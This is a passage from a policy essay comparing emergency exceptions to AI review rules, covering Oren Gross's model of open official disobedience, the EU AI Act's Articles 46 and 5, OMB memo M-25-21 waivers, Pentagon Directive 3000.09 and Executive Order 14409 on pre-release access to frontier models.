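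An acquittal on grounds of necessity should set only a weak precedent, because the court judges one act on its own facts and the next official can't be sure of the same result. But officials can make the result more predictable, as they did in Israel, where the attorney general's guidelines and the Shin Bet's secret rules let interrogators plan with the defence in mind.

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a third model in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Under it, an official who believes that only an illegal act will prevent a catastrophe may break the law, but must then admit it openly and let the public decide. The public can condemn the official through a prosecution, a lawsuit or an election, or ratify the act through a pardon, an acquittal or a new law. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he enlarged the army without the approval of Congress. He told Congress that he had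 taken this step, "whether strictly legal or not," trusting it to ratify his decision, and it did so that August.

Gross argues that open disobedience damages the prohibition less than a warrant does. The public can forgive one official and leave the prohibition as it was, so the next official takes the same personal risk. Gross hopes that officials who might go to prison will act only when they are convinced that a catastrophe is near.

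However, the public may be as frightened as the official was, and it may forgive so often that officials come to expect it. The public may also never get to judge what officials did. The CIA hid its interrogation programme, and prosecutors closed their investigation in 2012 without charging anyone. Gross could fairly reply that the secrecy broke the main condition of his model, but officials who fear punishment have a good reason to hide what they did.

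A company that followed Gross would send its half-tested model to the hospitals, publish a list of the tests it had skipped, and accept any penalty. A rich company might treat a fine as a business expense, so the threat of a fine would probably restrain it less than the threat of prison would restrain a police officer.

### Emergency clauses in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that sort emergency calls or decide which patients to treat first. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

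Article 46 lets a national regulator authorize a specific high-risk system before the provider has finished the assessment. The text, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, requires exceptional reasons, such as protecting public security, people's lives and health, the environment or key infrastructure. The authorization covers one country and lasts only while the assessment continues.

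Police and civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life may use the system first and ask for authorization during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

Article 46 lets a regulator authorize a system before its assessment is finished, but only if the regulator concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. This condition is demanding, because a regulator who already knew that the system complied would hardly need the assessment. Regulators will presumably have to judge from partial evidence, and the article does not specify how much is enough. Other member states and the European Commission then have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the authorization withdrawn.

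The clause would not help much in the hospital story. A hospital is neither a police force nor a civil protection authority, so someone would have to ask the regulator first, and Article 46 sets no deadline for an answer. But the hospital might not need the clause, because the Act does not generally treat software used only for cybersecurity as high-risk. The Act also does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) is about this exclusion.

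Article 5 of the Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places. A member state can make exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police can start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data and the results.

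Even in an emergency, the police must assess how the system will affect people's rights, although they can register it in the EU's database later. The judge mainly examines whether the use is necessary and proportionate. This review is a good check on a false claim of a kidnapping, but a judge is less likely to notice that the software misidentifies too many people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and left both emergency clauses unchanged. The requirements for most high-risk uses will now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they will begin in August 2028. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

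Until those dates, no assessment is required, so nobody needs Article 46 and regulators have no record of applying it. The postponement also departs much further from review than anything a regulator could authorize under the article, since it covers thousands of possible systems for at least 16 months. The facial recognition rules have applied since February 2025, but there seems to be no public count of urgent uses.

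### Waivers in the US government

American civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely effects and have people oversee it. They must stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce its risks.

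An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The officer must certify the waiver every year and can revoke it. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must publish their waivers with a justification.

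The agency can qualify for a waiver without an emergency. A backlog of benefit claims might impede critical operations as much as an epidemic would. The officer who grants waivers also has the job of promoting AI within the agency, and may therefore grant them generously.

Agencies can also exempt small, temporary pilot programmes. The same officer must certify each one, people should be able to opt out where possible, and the usual precautions still apply where practicable. A pilot is often a better choice than a waiver for an agency in a hurry, because it exposes fewer people to any fault. There does not seem to be a government-wide count of pilots or waivers.

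M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the previous administration's policy for those systems and gave officials 90 days to write a new one that was as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate.

The Pentagon has a separate rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive its senior review, both before development and before use in the field, in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The waiver cannot cover the legal review, but it can remove senior officials' check on whether the testing was good enough.

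Human Rights Watch (2023) calls such waivers a significant loophole. Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether a deputy secretary has ever granted one. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for those that did.

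Congress has since expanded an existing requirement to report on autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists the provision as "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". The reports go to Congress, so the public may not see them.

The directive may soon change. In June the White House told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument over what the new version should say. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the 2023 version in August, and no replacement seems to have become public since. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the danger that enemies would manipulate these weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops.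 That danger is easy to miss in a rushed review, because a weapon can work well until someone tries to fool it.

| | AI Act, Article 46 | AI Act, Article 5 (urgent cases) | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional threat to security, life, health, the environment or key infrastructure | A permitted search or a serious threat that cannot wait for approval | A precaution would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | "Urgent military need" |
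| Who decides | National regulator, though police and civil protection can start first | Police start, then a court or independent authority decides | The agency's chief AI officer | Deputy secretary of defense |
| Evidence required | A justified request and a finding that the system meets the Act's requirements | Objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate | A written assessment of the particular system and its use | None specified |
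| Time limit | Until the provider finishes the assessment | 24 hours to apply for approval | None, but the officer must certify the waiver yearly | None |
| Publication | Notice to member states and the Commission, without sensitive police data | Yearly totals | A public summary with a justification | None, but reports to Congress |
| After-the-fact review | 15 days for objections | The court's decision, plus notice to regulators | Yearly, by the same officer | None required |
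| If approval is later refused or withdrawn | Police and civil protection stop and discard the results | Police stop and delete the data and results | The agency must comply or stop using the system | No rule |

### Emergency release under Executive Order 14409

None of these rules governs how an American company releases a new frontier model. The closest thing to a review procedure for those releases is the government's request, under Executive Order 14409, for up to 30 days of access before "trusted partners" get a model. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026.

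The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director also sets the standard, using a classified test, so outsiders can't catch mistakes.

Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework contains an emergency clause.

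The order makes participation voluntary and expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing without a law to support it. On paper, a company in a hurry needs no waiver. It could give its model to the hospitals on the first day, or ask the government to finish early, since 30 days is a maximum. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the time is too short to find the risks.

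In practice, a company would take a considerable risk by ignoring the government. Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed the export controls that made Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and the Brennan Center (2026) thought the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

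Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress describes this as licensing in all but name. Both decisions came before officials had finished the framework, so they may not reliably show how it works now.

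For an emergency release, a company would probably have to phone an official and ask. Emil Michael rejected that arrangement when he thought Anthropic wanted it for missile attacks. The hospitals might also have trouble becoming trusted partners, because the government has published no criteria for them. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour one company over another, or give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. This case is hypothetical, but outsiders would have no published rule to compare the decision with.

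The government has a reasonable argument for keeping the test secret, since a company could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn what officials fear most. But that does not justify hiding the procedure. Officials could publish who decides, how long they have, and how to request a faster answer or appeal, without revealing any test questions. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers complained in August about the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

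The Federation of American Scientists suggests having government-funded research centres assess the tests, and publishing criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that outside assessors would add time, but thinks the delay is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, qualified staff and contracts with the Pentagon.

### How well the clauses answer the critics

The EU's clauses best answer the objection that emergency arguments assume too much certainty. They allow action without certainty that the crisis is real, but someone other than the police must examine the evidence, even if only the next day. Article 46 also requires the provider to finish the assessment, which gives the regulator a good chance of learning whether the emergency release was too risky.

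M-25-21 calls for written reasons, which can expose a weak argument, but the same officer writes and judges them. Directive 3000.09 sets no standard of evidence, so one deputy secretary could demand excellent evidence, but the next would not have to.

A short time limit probably prevents normalization better than strict wording does. If the harm from an undetected fault grows in proportion to the time in use, a year-long waiver allows about 17 times as much harm as a three-week one. Yearly certification is better than nothing, but an officer who approved a waiver once will usually find it easier to approve it again than to shut down a system that staff now depend on. Article 46 has a similar weakness. Its time limit depends on the provider, who may be in no hurry once the system is in use, so a fixed date would be safer.

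Publication limits precedent creep because outsiders can see whether each case is weaker than the one before. As written, M-25-21 does this best. But none of the four rules requires officials to publish the requests they refuse, so the public can't tell whether an office that granted 10 waivers received 11 requests or 500. Congress could keep the details of weapons secret and still publish yearly numbers for Directive 3000.09.

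Gross might object that all four rules have the same fault as a torture warrant, because they write the exception into the law. His objection is weaker for AI, because a written exception can erode the absolute ban on torture, but there is no absolute ban on skipping a review. A written exception with a deadline also gives an honest official a lawful way to act, so fewer people have to choose between obeying the rule and saving lives.

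Critics who say such rules are too slow have a good case against part of Article 46. It sets no deadline for the regulator, which could take a month to reply to a hospital that needs an answer within a day. The EU could fix this by letting hospitals and electricity companies use a system before it is approved, as the police already can, but then many more organisations could claim an emergency. A 24-hour deadline for the regulator would carry less risk, provided the regulator had staff on duty at weekends.

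The complaint about slowness is less convincing for weapons. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 concerns developing a weapon and giving it to troops. That usually takes months or years, so a few signatures need not add much delay.

Others complain that the exceptions are too easy to invoke. This seems right about both American waivers, although only one very senior official can grant the waiver in Directive 3000.09, which probably keeps the number down. But because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, a future secretary could let more people grant waivers without asking Congress. Hegseth has also set up a Barrier Removal Board to waive rules that are not in statute.

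Approval after the event is also prone to hindsight bias, since a judge will find it very hard to call a search unjustified if it found a kidnapped child. The police should therefore write down their reasons before they switch the system on, which takes only a few minutes even in an emergency.
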